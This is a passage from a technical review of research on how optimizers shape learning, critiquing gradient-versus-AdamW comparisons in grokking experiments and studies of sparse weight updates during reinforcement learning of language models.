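The most direct comparison of raw gradients with AdamW's updates comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) extracted leading directions from both at the same training checkpoints and measured how strongly each direction affected the networks' features. The gradient directions scored 23 to 94 times higher. Xu concludes that the gradient, not the optimizer's update, is the right object for studying how features form, but much of the gap in scores has explanations that don't favour the gradient.

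Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 equals 13, because 110 leaves a remainder of 13. Researchers train a network on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. Such networks often "grok", meaning they memorize the training pairs early, fail on the test pairs for a long time, and then improve quickly. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026), one-layer transformers memorized their training pairs within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy only after 6,500 to 21,000 steps. This delay lets researchers separate learning a general method from memorizing answers.

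Xu trained two-layer transformers with AdamW on addition, subtraction, multiplication and $a^2+b^2$, all modulo 97. Some networks learned a single operation, while another learned all four at once, with a shared body, a separate output layer for each operation, and a loss equal to the sum of the four operations' losses.

### The coupling ratio

Xu studied only the 131,072 attention weights, which control how a transformer moves information between positions. In the single-task runs, Xu saved the weights every 25 steps and took the difference between consecutive checkpoints as the update, so each update is the sum of 25 optimizer steps. For comparison, Xu computed the raw gradient at each checkpoint on the same batch of 512 examples.

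Xu stacked twenty consecutive updates, or twenty consecutive gradients, as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the rows' squared length lies along each. Xu kept the first three directions, moved the window of twenty forward by one checkpoint, and repeated the calculation.

The feature probe comes from Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. Near any one input, a network behaves approximately like a linear function, and its "centroid" is a vector that summarizes that function. Their hypothesis identifies a network's features with directions among its centroids. Xu used a simplified centroid $\mu_x$, the derivative of the correct answer's score with respect to the embedded input $x$. To score a unit direction $v$, Xu moved the attention weights a small distance $h$ both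 ways along it and measured the change in the centroids of 1,024 inputs:

$$A(v) = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_x \left\lVert \frac{\mu_x(w+hv)-\mu_x(w-hv)}{2h}\right\rVert^2, \qquad R(v) = \frac{A(v)}{\mathrm{median}_j\, A(r_j)}$$

Because the $r_j$ are twenty random directions, the coupling ratio $R$ is about 1 for a typical random direction. $R$ compares squared distances, so a ratio of 9 means the centroids move three times as far as they do for a random direction, and a ratio of 220 means about fifteen times as far.

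The ratio is also closely related to a location share. If we add up $A$ over 131,072 perpendicular directions, we get the centroids' total sensitivity to the attention weights, and a random direction accounts for 1/131,072 of it on average. A direction with a ratio of 220 accounts for roughly 0.17%, which is large for a single direction but leaves most of the sensitivity in other directions.

### One task and four tasks

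In the single-task runs, the ratios peaked at the following values, averaged over the three leading directions. Each seed is a run with different random choices, such as the starting weights.

| Operation | From updates, seed 42 | From gradients, seed 42 | From gradients, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9.0 | 202 | 202–229 |
| Subtraction | 3.5 | 259 | 126–259 |
| Multiplication | 3.5 | 327 | 101–327 |
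| $a^2+b^2$ | 3.6 | 115 | 109–139 |

Xu repeated the update measurement for addition on other seeds and found peaks of 8 to 12. The gap between the two methods is much larger than the variation between seeds. The ranking of the operations is less reliable, since multiplication has the highest gradient ratio in seed 42 and the lowest in seed 137.

The peaks also come at different times. The update ratios were highest before grokking, then fell to 1.6 for multiplication and 1.1 for $a^2+b^2$ by the end of training. The gradient ratios stayed high after grokking. In the addition run, they averaged 61 at step 2,000, before grokking, and 174 at step 3,975, after grokking. Comparing the ratios before grokking would still favour gradients, but by less than comparing their peaks.

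In the four-task network, the update directions had ratios between 0.1 and 0.9 throughout training, so they affected the centroids less than random directions did. The network still learned all four operations to at least 99% accuracy. Xu then computed a separate gradient for each operation and found ratios of about 20 to 45 by the end of training, though the ratio for multiplication was somewhat lower.

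Xu calls the four-task result the main contribution, but two things changed between the measurements. The updates came from the summed loss of all four tasks, while each gradient came from one task:

| | All four tasks summed | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | not reported | about 20–45 |
| AdamW updates | 0.1–0.9 | not reported |

Summing the gradients could lower the ratio by itself. If two tasks have gradients (1, 5) and (1, −5), their sum is (2, 0), so the gradient for the second weight cancels even though both tasks are most sensitive to that weight. Plain SGD on the summed loss would follow that direction too. Filling in the upper left cell would show how much of the gap comes from summing and how much from AdamW. Xu could have done this by adding the four stored gradients at each checkpoint.

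### Why gradients score so well

The coupling ratio favours gradients by construction, because the loss gradient and the centroid are built from the same Jacobians, the tables of derivatives that relate each layer's outputs to its inputs and weights. Xu acknowledges this for the single-task runs, calling the highest value, 648 for the gradient at a single checkpoint, "near-tautologically large".

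A network with two weights shows the problem. Let its output be $abx$, so that its centroid, the derivative with respect to $x$, is $ab$. The gradient of any loss on this output is a multiple of $(b, a)$. The direction in weight space that changes $ab$ fastest is also $(b, a)$. The raw gradient therefore has the highest possible coupling ratio, whatever the loss and whether or not the network has learned anything. With $a=1$ and $b=3$, the ratios are:

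| Direction | Squared change in the centroid | Coupling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, (3, 1) | 10 | 2.0 |
| Sign of the gradient, (1, 1) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Weight decay, (1, 3) | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Random direction, on average | 5 | 1.0 |

In a real network the match is not exact, but it is strong from the beginning. At step 0, when the weights of Xu's addition network were still random, the gradient had a ratio of 20, higher than any ratio Xu found for updates in the single-task runs. The raw gradient would therefore have outscored the updates even on an untrained network, although its later rise to more than 600 presumably reflects something about training.

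The peak ratio fell from 648 with one gradient in the window to 212 with twenty and 140 with forty. Xu interprets the window as a filter that removes short-lived fluctuations and keeps the persistent part of the gradient. Xu concludes that the rolling decomposition adds little in single-task training, where the current gradient gives a higher ratio, but argues that the decomposition is needed with four tasks.

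The ratio also shouldn't be treated as a measure of where learning happened because it gives the effect of a step of fixed length and leaves out how far training moved along a direction. A direction with a ratio of 4 changes the centroids about a seventh as much per unit of movement as one with a ratio of 200, so the two have about the same effect if the optimizer moves seven times as far along the first. To find which movements formed a feature, we would multiply the centroids' sensitivity by the actual steps and add up the products, as with the concept readouts described earlier.

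The simplified centroid is another weakness. Xu compared it with the full centroid at three checkpoints. Their leading directions agreed well after grokking (cosine 0.79) but hardly at all in the middle of training (cosine 0.04), when the network is forming its features.

### What AdamW might add or remove

Xu proposes four reasons updates score lower: momentum, Adam's adaptive scaling of each weight, weight decay, and cancellation between the gradients of competing tasks. Xu did not switch these off one at a time, so we can only estimate each one's importance.

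Cancellation between tasks can't explain the single-task results. Momentum seems unlikely to explain much of them, since with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ it averages over about ten steps, and each update already sums 25 steps. Adaptive scaling could matter more. If it kept only the signs of the gradient's entries, and those entries followed a bell curve, about 64% of the step's squared length would still lie along the gradient. A fall of twentyfold or more would require the gradient to be concentrated in a small fraction of the weights. This is possible, but Xu does not report how the gradient is distributed across the weights.

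Part of the difference would remain without AdamW, because the updates come from many batches and 25 successive settings of the weights, whereas the gradients all come from the same 512 examples. With checkpoints 25 steps apart, the two methods would agree only roughly even under pure gradient descent, although Xu states that they would agree in that case.

Weight decay is a strong candidate because it always pulls weights towards zero. At Xu's settings, it shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, or about 2.5% between checkpoints. A singular value decomposition picks out what successive rows have in common, so a small, steady pull can outrank larger movements that keep changing direction.

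A companion paper, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026), measured this pull on two other tasks. In the Dyck task, a transformer with about 150,000 weights reads a balanced sequence of parentheses and predicts the nesting depth at each position. In the SCAN task, a transformer with about 1.5 million weights translates commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so each update splits exactly into a gradient part and a decay part.

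Xu found the leading direction of five consecutive updates and calculated how much of the movement along it came from each part. The gradient part supplied:

| Task | Before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

Around the time of grokking, then, the leading update direction mostly reflects shrinkage rather than learning. Xu describes a lifecycle in which the direction changes from learning to compression, but on the Dyck task the gradient part is dominant again late in training. The gradient part includes momentum and the division by the root second moment, so the split isolates weight decay but doesn't separate the raw gradient from Adam's other effects.

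These results don't apply directly to modular arithmetic. Xu classifies it as a task in which the gradient part stays high after grokking, but gives no figure. If that is right, weight decay would not explain the low update ratios there, at least late in training.

In the companion paper, moving the weights slightly along the first leading direction after grokking on the Dyck task hardly changed the model's output, but deleting the weights' components along the first two leading directions cut accuracy by about 58 percentage points. Deleting two random directions had no measurable effect. Xu argues that the model depends on how the leading direction is oriented and not on its position along it. Weight decay may be a simpler explanation. It moves the weights along their own direction, so a leading direction that comes from decay probably overlaps heavily with the weight vector. Deleting that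 direction would remove a large part of the weights, while deleting a random one removes almost nothing. A fairer control would remove the same amount of weight as well as the same number of directions.

### When epsilon takes over

Adam's per-weight rescaling can also disappear when gradients are very small. The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's divisor is usually too small to have any effect, but once a network fits its data almost perfectly, its gradients can become even smaller than $\epsilon$. The update is then close to $\hat m/\epsilon$, with nearly the same divisor for every weight, so AdamW becomes gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$, plus weight decay.

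Suppose two weights have root second moments of $2\times10^{-9}$ and $10^{-10}$. Without $\epsilon$, Adam would enlarge the second weight's momentum twenty times as much as the first's. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the divisors are $1.2\times10^{-8}$ and $1.01\times10^{-8}$, which differ by less than 20%.

Mehendale and Chopra found this regime in a network with one hidden layer that they trained on modular addition with squared-error loss. The network grokked at about step 12,600. By step 20,000, 87% of its weights had root second moments below $\epsilon$, and by step 100,000 nearly all of them did. To check that AdamW was now acting like a simpler optimizer, Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with different optimizers and compared the effective rank of the first weight matrix, a measure of how many directions the matrix uses:

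| Effective learning rate | AdamW | Gradient descent | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117.8 | 117.8 | 117.8 |
| 10,000 | 114.8 | 114.6 | 114.6 |
| 100,000 (the original setting) | 104.8 | 108.3 | 103.8 |

So AdamW's step is not always far from the gradient in direction. In this regime, momentum and weight decay still separate the two, but rescaling contributes little. With the same settings, the choice between gradient and step can therefore matter a great deal in one phase of training and much less in a later one. Xu's transformers may also have entered this regime late in training, but Xu does not report their second moments. Anyone with the saved optimizer state can check by comparing $\sqrt{\hat v}$ with $\epsilon$.

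### Removing directions and keeping them

A high coupling ratio does not show that a network needs a direction in order to learn. To test for this, Xu trained networks on addition and multiplication while removing the three leading directions from every attention update, or while removing everything except those three. For comparison, Xu did the same with three random directions, drawn afresh at each step. The rest of the network trained normally. The mean steps to grokking on addition, over three seeds, were:

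| Condition | Projecting AdamW's update | Projecting the gradient before AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3,342 | 3,358 |
| Remove the leading three | 2,758 | 3,300 |
| Keep only the leading three | 1,683 | 1,525 |
| Remove a random three | 3,417 | 3,358 |
| Keep only a random three | 1,467 | 1,425 |

Removing the leading directions did not prevent grokking. Keeping only three directions roughly halved the time to grokking, and random directions worked at least as well as the leading ones. With gradient projection, the leading directions sped up grokking by a factor of 2.20 and random ones by a factor of 2.36. Xu concludes that the leading directions are useful for diagnosis but not uniquely causal, and that the speedup comes from restricting the update to three dimensions.

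That last step is doubtful. Three random directions out of 131,072 contain on average 0.002% of an update's squared length, or about 0.5% of its length. If Xu projected the whole update at every step, as described, the random projections over 1,467 steps would add up to a movement about a fifth as long as one ordinary step, so the attention weights would barely have left their starting values. Perhaps the networks grokked faster because their attention was almost frozen and the remaining layers did the learning. The random directions gave faster grokking than the leading ones in all six pairs of runs with update projection, which is consistent with this explanation. Xu does not report a control in which the attention weights are frozen.

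When Xu projected the gradient instead, AdamW's normalization would have restored the steps to roughly their usual size, but with random directions the steps would have been mostly noise. They also would not have stayed within three dimensions, because momentum combines steps with different random directions and the rescaling then moves the result out of the span of those directions. In both versions, attention would have learned very little from the loss when the directions were random.

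Mehendale and Chopra give another reason to be careful about controls. They limited the rank of weight matrices, rather than of updates, by writing a matrix as the product of two thinner ones. In their one-hidden-layer network, writing the matrix as a product sped up grokking seven- to eightfold even without a limit on rank. Limiting the rank delayed grokking compared with a control whose matrix was also written as a product. In the transformer, limiting the rank of the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

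The ranking of optimizers by grokking speed can also depend on how grokking is defined. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) found that the ranking can reverse when accuracy must stay above a threshold instead of just crossing it once. Xu used a 98% threshold with a patience requirement, which should reduce this problem.

### Projection before and after the optimizer

Removing the leading directions from AdamW's update made addition grok 1.21 times faster. When Xu instead removed them from the gradient before passing it to AdamW, there was no effect (1.02 times). Xu considers the second method cleaner and attributes the 1.21 times speedup to AdamW's running averages, which still contained the full gradient.

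The two methods differ because the result of projecting and rescaling depends on which comes first. For example, removing the direction (1, 1) from the gradient (3, 1) subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). If the optimizer then rescales the two components by 1 and 0.25, the step is proportional to (1, −0.25). Its dot product with (1, 1) is 0.75 instead of zero, so the step again has a component along the removed direction. Rescaling first gives (3, 0.25), and removing (1, 1) from this leaves (1.375, −1.375), which has no component along (1, 1).

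In general, let $n$ be the removed direction, $g$ the projected gradient and $D$ the diagonal matrix of rescaling factors, with average $\bar d$. Because $n^{\top}g=0$,

$$n^{\top}Dg = n^{\top}(D-\bar d I)\,g$$

In the example, $\bar d$ is 0.625 and the right-hand side is $0.375\times1 + (-0.375)\times(-1) = 0.75$. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) uses this relation to show that the leakage is at most proportional to how unequal the rescaling factors are, so there is none when they are all equal. Adam's momentum can also reintroduce a removed direction if earlier gradients contained it, and AdamW's weight decay can do the same because it bypasses the projection and acts directly on the weights.

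This weakens Xu's interpretation. Gradient projection keeps the leading directions out of the optimizer's new inputs, but not necessarily out of its steps. Only update projection guarantees that the step contains none of them. The 1.21-times speedup may have disappeared because gradient projection was cleaner, or because it left some of the directions in the steps. The speedup may also have been chance, since there were only three seeds, and on multiplication one of the three networks grokked more slowly with the directions removed.

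Other researchers have met the same problem in larger models, where they use projection to stop training on one task from damaging another. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *UP-MOPD* that projecting before the optimizer is equivalent to projecting after it under plain SGD, and that rescaling the components of a step by positive factors can turn a step that lowers two losses into one that raises one of them. In their example, the losses have gradients (2, −1) and (0, 3), and a descent step along their average, (1, 1), lowers both losses to first order. If the optimizer multiplies the first weight's update by 0.1, the step becomes (−0.1, −1), and the first loss changes by $2\times(-0.1) + (-1)\times(-1) = +0.8$ per unit of learning rate.

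Zhu and colleagues trained a language model to combine medical and general skills. Projecting AdamW's proposed update gave an average score of 60.03 on eight tests, compared with 59.00 for projecting the gradient and 59.13 for no projection. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, found a far larger difference in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion weights on a new task and tried to preserve its correct answers to old questions. The model kept 5% of those answers without projection, 98% when they projected the gradient before Adam, and 7% when they projected the update afterwards. Each of the eight runs used only 23 old questions, but the result was similar on a separate set of questions with stricter scoring, at 55% for projection before Adam and 4% for projection afterwards.

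Projecting the gradient before Adam worked better here, even though projecting the update controls each step more tightly. Ma and colleagues explain that the constraint covers only the first-order effect on a sample of old questions. Curvature, and differences between the sample and the behaviour one wants to protect, can still raise the old loss over many steps. Projecting before Adam also changes Adam's running averages and therefore every later step, which may explain the better result.

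### Is the gradient the right object?

The raw gradient is good for finding directions to which a feature is sensitive, especially when several tasks share a network, because one can compute a separate gradient for each task. Xu's results support this use, but they do not show that training formed the features along those directions. Only the optimizer's steps changed the weights, and some of what Xu treats as contamination affected what the networks learned.

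Xu describes weight decay as a drift unrelated to feature formation, but when Xu turned it off in the addition task, the network failed to grok within 8,000 steps, whether or not its updates were restricted to three directions. No network in the companion paper grokked without weight decay either. It is not always necessary, though. Mehendale and Chopra's network with squared-error loss grokked at the same step with or without it. Weight decay can also change features after grokking. When Xu removed it from a Dyck network that had already grokked, accuracy stayed at 97%, while the fit of a linear probe for nesting depth rose from 0.85 to 0.99. Doubling the decay lowered the fit to 0.71. A small nonlinear probe reached 0.99 in every case, so the network had kept the information but stored it in a different form.

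Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, show that such terms can also change where a network carries out a computation. They trained a network with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. All the learning rules that led to grokking produced the same method, in which the network represents numbers as angles on circles and adds the angles. The number of neurons that carried out the method varied widely. To count them, Sager and colleagues took the length $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

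$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This count equals 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of the same length and 1 if only one neuron has any. With Adam and weight decay, it was about 154. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to the same length for every neuron, it rose to 254. Adjusting only each neuron's weight decay gave the same result. When they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged, the computation stayed concentrated. The concentration therefore depended on the size of a neuron's gradient relative to the decay acting on it, which cannot be determined from the raw gradient alone. They added the decay to the gradient before Adam's rescaling, so their figures do not carry over directly to AdamW.

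All of this evidence on grokking comes from preprints, and nearly all of it from small networks. Xu's comparison of gradients and updates used a single modulus, one basic architecture, one set of AdamW settings and at most three seeds, and Xu has not tested whether the results extend to large language models. A more decisive experiment would take little compute at this scale. It would start from a saved checkpoint and its optimizer state, compute a single AdamW step, and then recompute that step on the same batch, once without momentum, once without rescaling and once without weight decay. Multiplying each version by the sensitivity of a probe whose Jacobians overlap less with those in the loss gradient would show how much each part of the optimizer contributes to the feature.

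## Reinforcement learning: which weights change under SGD and AdamW

If the optimizer affects where a network learns, training the same model with two different optimizers should change its weights in different places. Researchers have tested this on language models in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that score high. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

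This work began with *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of their weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly every weight matrix in similar proportions.

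Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the changed weights as a small subnetwork in which the learning happens. To test this, they retrained the starting model with the gradients of all other weights set to zero. In two experiments, the average score was slightly higher than after full training (41.9 versus 40.3, and 72.2 versus 69.8). More than 90% of the weights ended within 0.00001 of their values in the fully trained model, and all were within 0.0001.

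Agreement within the second tolerance is weak evidence. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is common in this kind of training, Adam needs about a hundred steps in the same direction to move a weight by 0.0001. Two models could agree that closely because neither had moved far from the start. The scores show that the subnetwork is sufficient for the learning, but other sets of weights might be too.

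### Changing the optimizer

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, varied the optimizer. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, and also trained Qwen3-1.7B on programming and a set of synthetic puzzles. They mostly used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Besides AdamW and plain SGD, they tried SGD with momentum, which lacks AdamW's per-weight rescaling, and RMSProp, which has the rescaling but no momentum.

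The mean scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, were:

| Optimizer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 69.5 | 58.2 | 27.6 |
| SGD | 70.0 | 56.8 | 29.6 |
| SGD with momentum | 67.3 | 57.7 | 27.9 |
| RMSProp | 71.1 | 59.0 | 28.4 |

No optimizer is consistently better, and the small differences mean little because two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each. One problem on either one changes a model's mean by about 0.6 points. On programming, SGD scored about 8 points higher than AdamW on first attempts, which is unusual because SGD normally does badly at training large transformers.

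The weights differed far more than the scores. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the share of unchanged weights and the effective rank of the weight change were:

| | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | SGD: 99.99% unchanged, rank 26.11 | SGD with momentum: 99.99% unchanged, rank 25.92 |
| With rescaling | RMSProp: 86.47% unchanged, rank 84.97 | AdamW: 91.30% unchanged, rank 88.48 |

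AdamW therefore changed roughly 700 million of the approximately eight billion weights, while SGD changed fewer than about a million. The effective rank is the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the squared length of a weight matrix's change. It is averaged over matrices and apparently given as a percentage of the maximum.

The denser, higher-rank changes are associated with rescaling. Adding momentum to SGD made almost no difference to either measure, while the two optimizers that rescale each changed hundreds of times as many weights as either of the two that don't. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern. AdamW's weight decay can't explain the difference, because at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay strength of 0.01 it shrinks each weight by only one part in a hundred million per step.

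RMSProp also changed more weights than AdamW, but this is poor evidence that momentum reduces the number of weights that change. Mukherjee and colleagues tried RMSProp at learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ and kept the better one, and the higher rate would change more weights even without any effect from momentum.

The low rank under SGD is partly due to the sparsity. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.01% of the entries is about 1,700. A matrix with 1,700 nonzero entries has a rank of at most 1,700, or 41% of the maximum, regardless of the gradients. This limit has no effect under AdamW, since 8.7% of the matrix is more than a million entries.

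### Why small steps disappear

Most large language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only about two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, and near 0.1 it is about 0.0005. If an optimizer step changes a weight of 0.1 by only 0.000001, the result rounds back to the old value. A thousand such steps would still leave the weight unchanged, because each result is rounded before the next step.

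To avoid this, training software usually keeps a second copy of every weight in a 32-bit format, in which values near 0.1 are less than 0.00000001 apart. The optimizer updates this master copy, and the software rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. After about 250 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction, the master copy passes the midpoint between two bfloat16 values, and the rounded weight changes to the next value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes this delay and proposes random rounding instead, with probabilities that make the rounded weight correct on average.

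Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise concludes that a nearly dense 32-bit update can leave about 99% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged. So a bfloat16 weight can stay the same even when its gradient and its optimizer update are both nonzero.

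Adam's steps are usually no larger than about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A step must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its rounded value. Weights larger than about 0.0008 made up 95% to 98% of each model Miahi and Belilovsky studied, and at their learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a single step is too small to change the rounded value of most of these weights, so changes appear only as steps accumulate.

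For SGD the size of the gradient matters too. Suppose two weights near 0.01 start exactly on bfloat16 values, and each has a constant gradient. The rounded value changes once the weight has moved by about 0.00003:

| Gradient | Steps until the change shows under SGD, learning rate 0.1 | Steps under AdamW, learning rate 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | about 610 | about 31 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | about 31 |

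In a run of 270 steps, both weights would change under AdamW but only the second would change under SGD. Real gradients vary in sign, so AdamW would take longer than in this example. The example supports the conjecture of Mukherjee and colleagues that AdamW's rescaling enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise suppress. However, their memory estimate includes a 32-bit master copy of the weights for both optimizers. If their runs had one, rounding only hid the small updates until enough of them had accumulated.

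### Learning rates and the threshold

The learning rate was also different, at $10^{-6}$ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD in nearly all runs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AdamW also divides each update by the square root of the gradient's second moment. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore calculated how far AdamW moves each weight per unit of momentum. This effective rate ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most weights between 1 and 10. If they used the second moment without Adam's correction for early steps, the true rates at step 50 would be about 4.5 times lower. Either way, SGD's rate of 0.1 was near the bottom of the range. Most weights therefore took smaller steps under SGD for the same gradient, which would leave more of them unchanged.

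Mukherjee and colleagues could have used a higher learning rate for SGD. When they varied it for Qwen3-8B, rates of 0.1 and 1 gave similar final rewards, and training collapsed only at 10. A rate of 1 would make each step ten times larger than a rate of 0.1 and should change many more weights. But they tracked only rewards in this comparison, not the number of changed weights, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the optimizers comes from rescaling and how much from the choice of 0.1.

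In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in their own reinforcement learning runs, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. They, like Miahi and Belilovsky, also cite another group's experiment in which 32-bit weights removed most or all of the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues report that the higher precision did not improve the model's performance.

Another problem is how the studies count unchanged weights. Both papers by Mukherjee and colleagues treat a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. This threshold misses no changes in weights above about 0.002, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are more than 0.00001 apart, but it can miss real changes in smaller weights. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which passes more than a hundred bfloat16 values but still counts as unchanged.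 They used a relative threshold equivalent to checking whether the stored values are identical, and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning. Some of the difference from the earlier range must come from the choice of models.

The fixed threshold could seriously distort the comparison with SGD. Near 0.0001, bfloat16 values are about 0.0000005 apart, so even SGD's small steps can change a weight of that size. In the models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 2.4% to 5.2% of the weights were below about 0.0008. If SGD changed a fifth of these weights by less than the threshold, its true share of changed weights would be 0.5% to 1%, not 0.01%. AdamW would still have changed more weights, but perhaps ten or twenty times as many instead of hundreds of times as many. Counting the weights whose stored values are identical before and after training would settle the question.

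### Momentum and the current gradient

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how well AdamW's momentum agreed with the gradient of the next batch. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, meaning almost the same direction, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, meaning almost perpendicular. According to the paper's appendix, each figure comes from a single step, step 50, of one run of Qwen3-1.7B on programming data, and covers 430 million weights. They recorded the gradient $g_t$ before the step and the momentum $m_t$ after it, and recovered the earlier momentum from

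$$m_{t-1} = \frac{m_t - 0.1\,g_t}{0.9}$$

They attribute the near-zero value to changing conditions: the model generates its own training answers, so old gradients go out of date as it changes. But noise could produce the same value. Each answer receives only one reward, and if the gradients of successive batches are mostly independent noise, their average will be nearly perpendicular to the next gradient even when nothing has changed. One could test this by freezing the model and comparing gradients from several fresh batches. The gradients would point in similar directions if the problem was outdated gradients, and would remain nearly perpendicular if it was noise.

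A single batch's gradient is a poor guide to an AdamW step in reinforcement learning. The new momentum includes a tenth of the current gradient. If successive gradients are independent and equally long, the cosine between the momentum and the current gradient is about 0.44, so the current gradient's direction accounts for about 19% of the momentum's squared length. AdamW's rescaling can reduce the agreement further. In supervised fine-tuning, the same batch's gradient would have matched the momentum's direction almost perfectly, at least at the one step measured.

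Mukherjee and colleagues argue that rescaling also matters less in reinforcement learning because the root second moments varied less between weights, with a standard deviation 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. This argument is weak, because making every gradient 22 times smaller would shrink the standard deviation just as much without changing Adam's steps, as long as $\epsilon$ stayed negligible. Rescaling matters when the second moments vary a lot relative to their size, and the wide range of effective rates suggests that they still do. The benchmark scores are better evidence that reinforcement learning can do without rescaling.

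### What the Fisher matrix adds

Rounding explains why small changes disappear, but not why some weights have small gradients to begin with. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, look for the answer in the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The entry for weight $w_i$ is $F_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$, where $h_i$ is the derivative of the log-probability of an answer that the model itself wrote. If $r$ is an answer's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward for its question, the expected gradient of the reward satisfies

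$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(r-\bar r)\,h_i\right], \qquad |g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(r-\bar r)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A weight that hardly affects the model's answers must have a small expected gradient, whatever the reward measures.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why so many entries are small. $F_i$ depends on how differently a weight affects the scores of possible next words. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that favours drinks in general might raise the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average sensitivity was 0.16 times as large when the possible next words were weighted by the model's probabilities as when they were weighted equally. After 1,000 training steps, the ratio was 0.04.

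In the same model, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% by chance. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the highest-Fisher weights, chosen once before training, and compared them with random sets of the same size. The model began at 22.65% on a mathematics benchmark and reached 56.41% with all weights trainable:

| Trainable weights | Highest-Fisher weights | Random weights |
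|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65% | 23.21% |
| 0.1% | 51.41% | 23.90% |
| 1% | 55.03% | 31.07% |
| 5% | 56.01% | 47.59% |

These results support the idea that a very small set of weights is enough for reinforcement learning, but they also show that the set isn't unique, since a random 5% of weights achieved about 74% of the full improvement. The comparison may understate what random sets can do, because all the runs used AdamW at the same learning rate. Each trainable weight therefore moved about as far in one set as in another, but moving insensitive weights changed the model's answers less. A higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

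The Fisher account fits SGD better than AdamW. Under SGD, a small expected gradient means a small expected step. AdamW divides each weight's averaged gradient by the square root of its second moment. If past gradients are mostly noise and the rewards' deviations are unrelated to $h_i$, the second moment is roughly proportional to $F_i$, so the division cancels the $\sqrt{F_i}$ in the bound. A weight with a Fisher value 10,000 times smaller than another's could have an expected gradient 100 times smaller but an AdamW step of similar size.

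Kunstner and colleagues' objection to treating Adam's second moment as a Fisher estimate is weaker here, because the model's own answers replace fixed training labels. The match is still only approximate, because the rewards weight the gradients. This interpretation would explain why the optimizers that rescale gradients changed so many more weights, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They note that their bound covers expected gradients at fixed weights, and that explaining accumulated changes would require accounting for gradient noise and the optimizer.

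### Reading a map of changed weights

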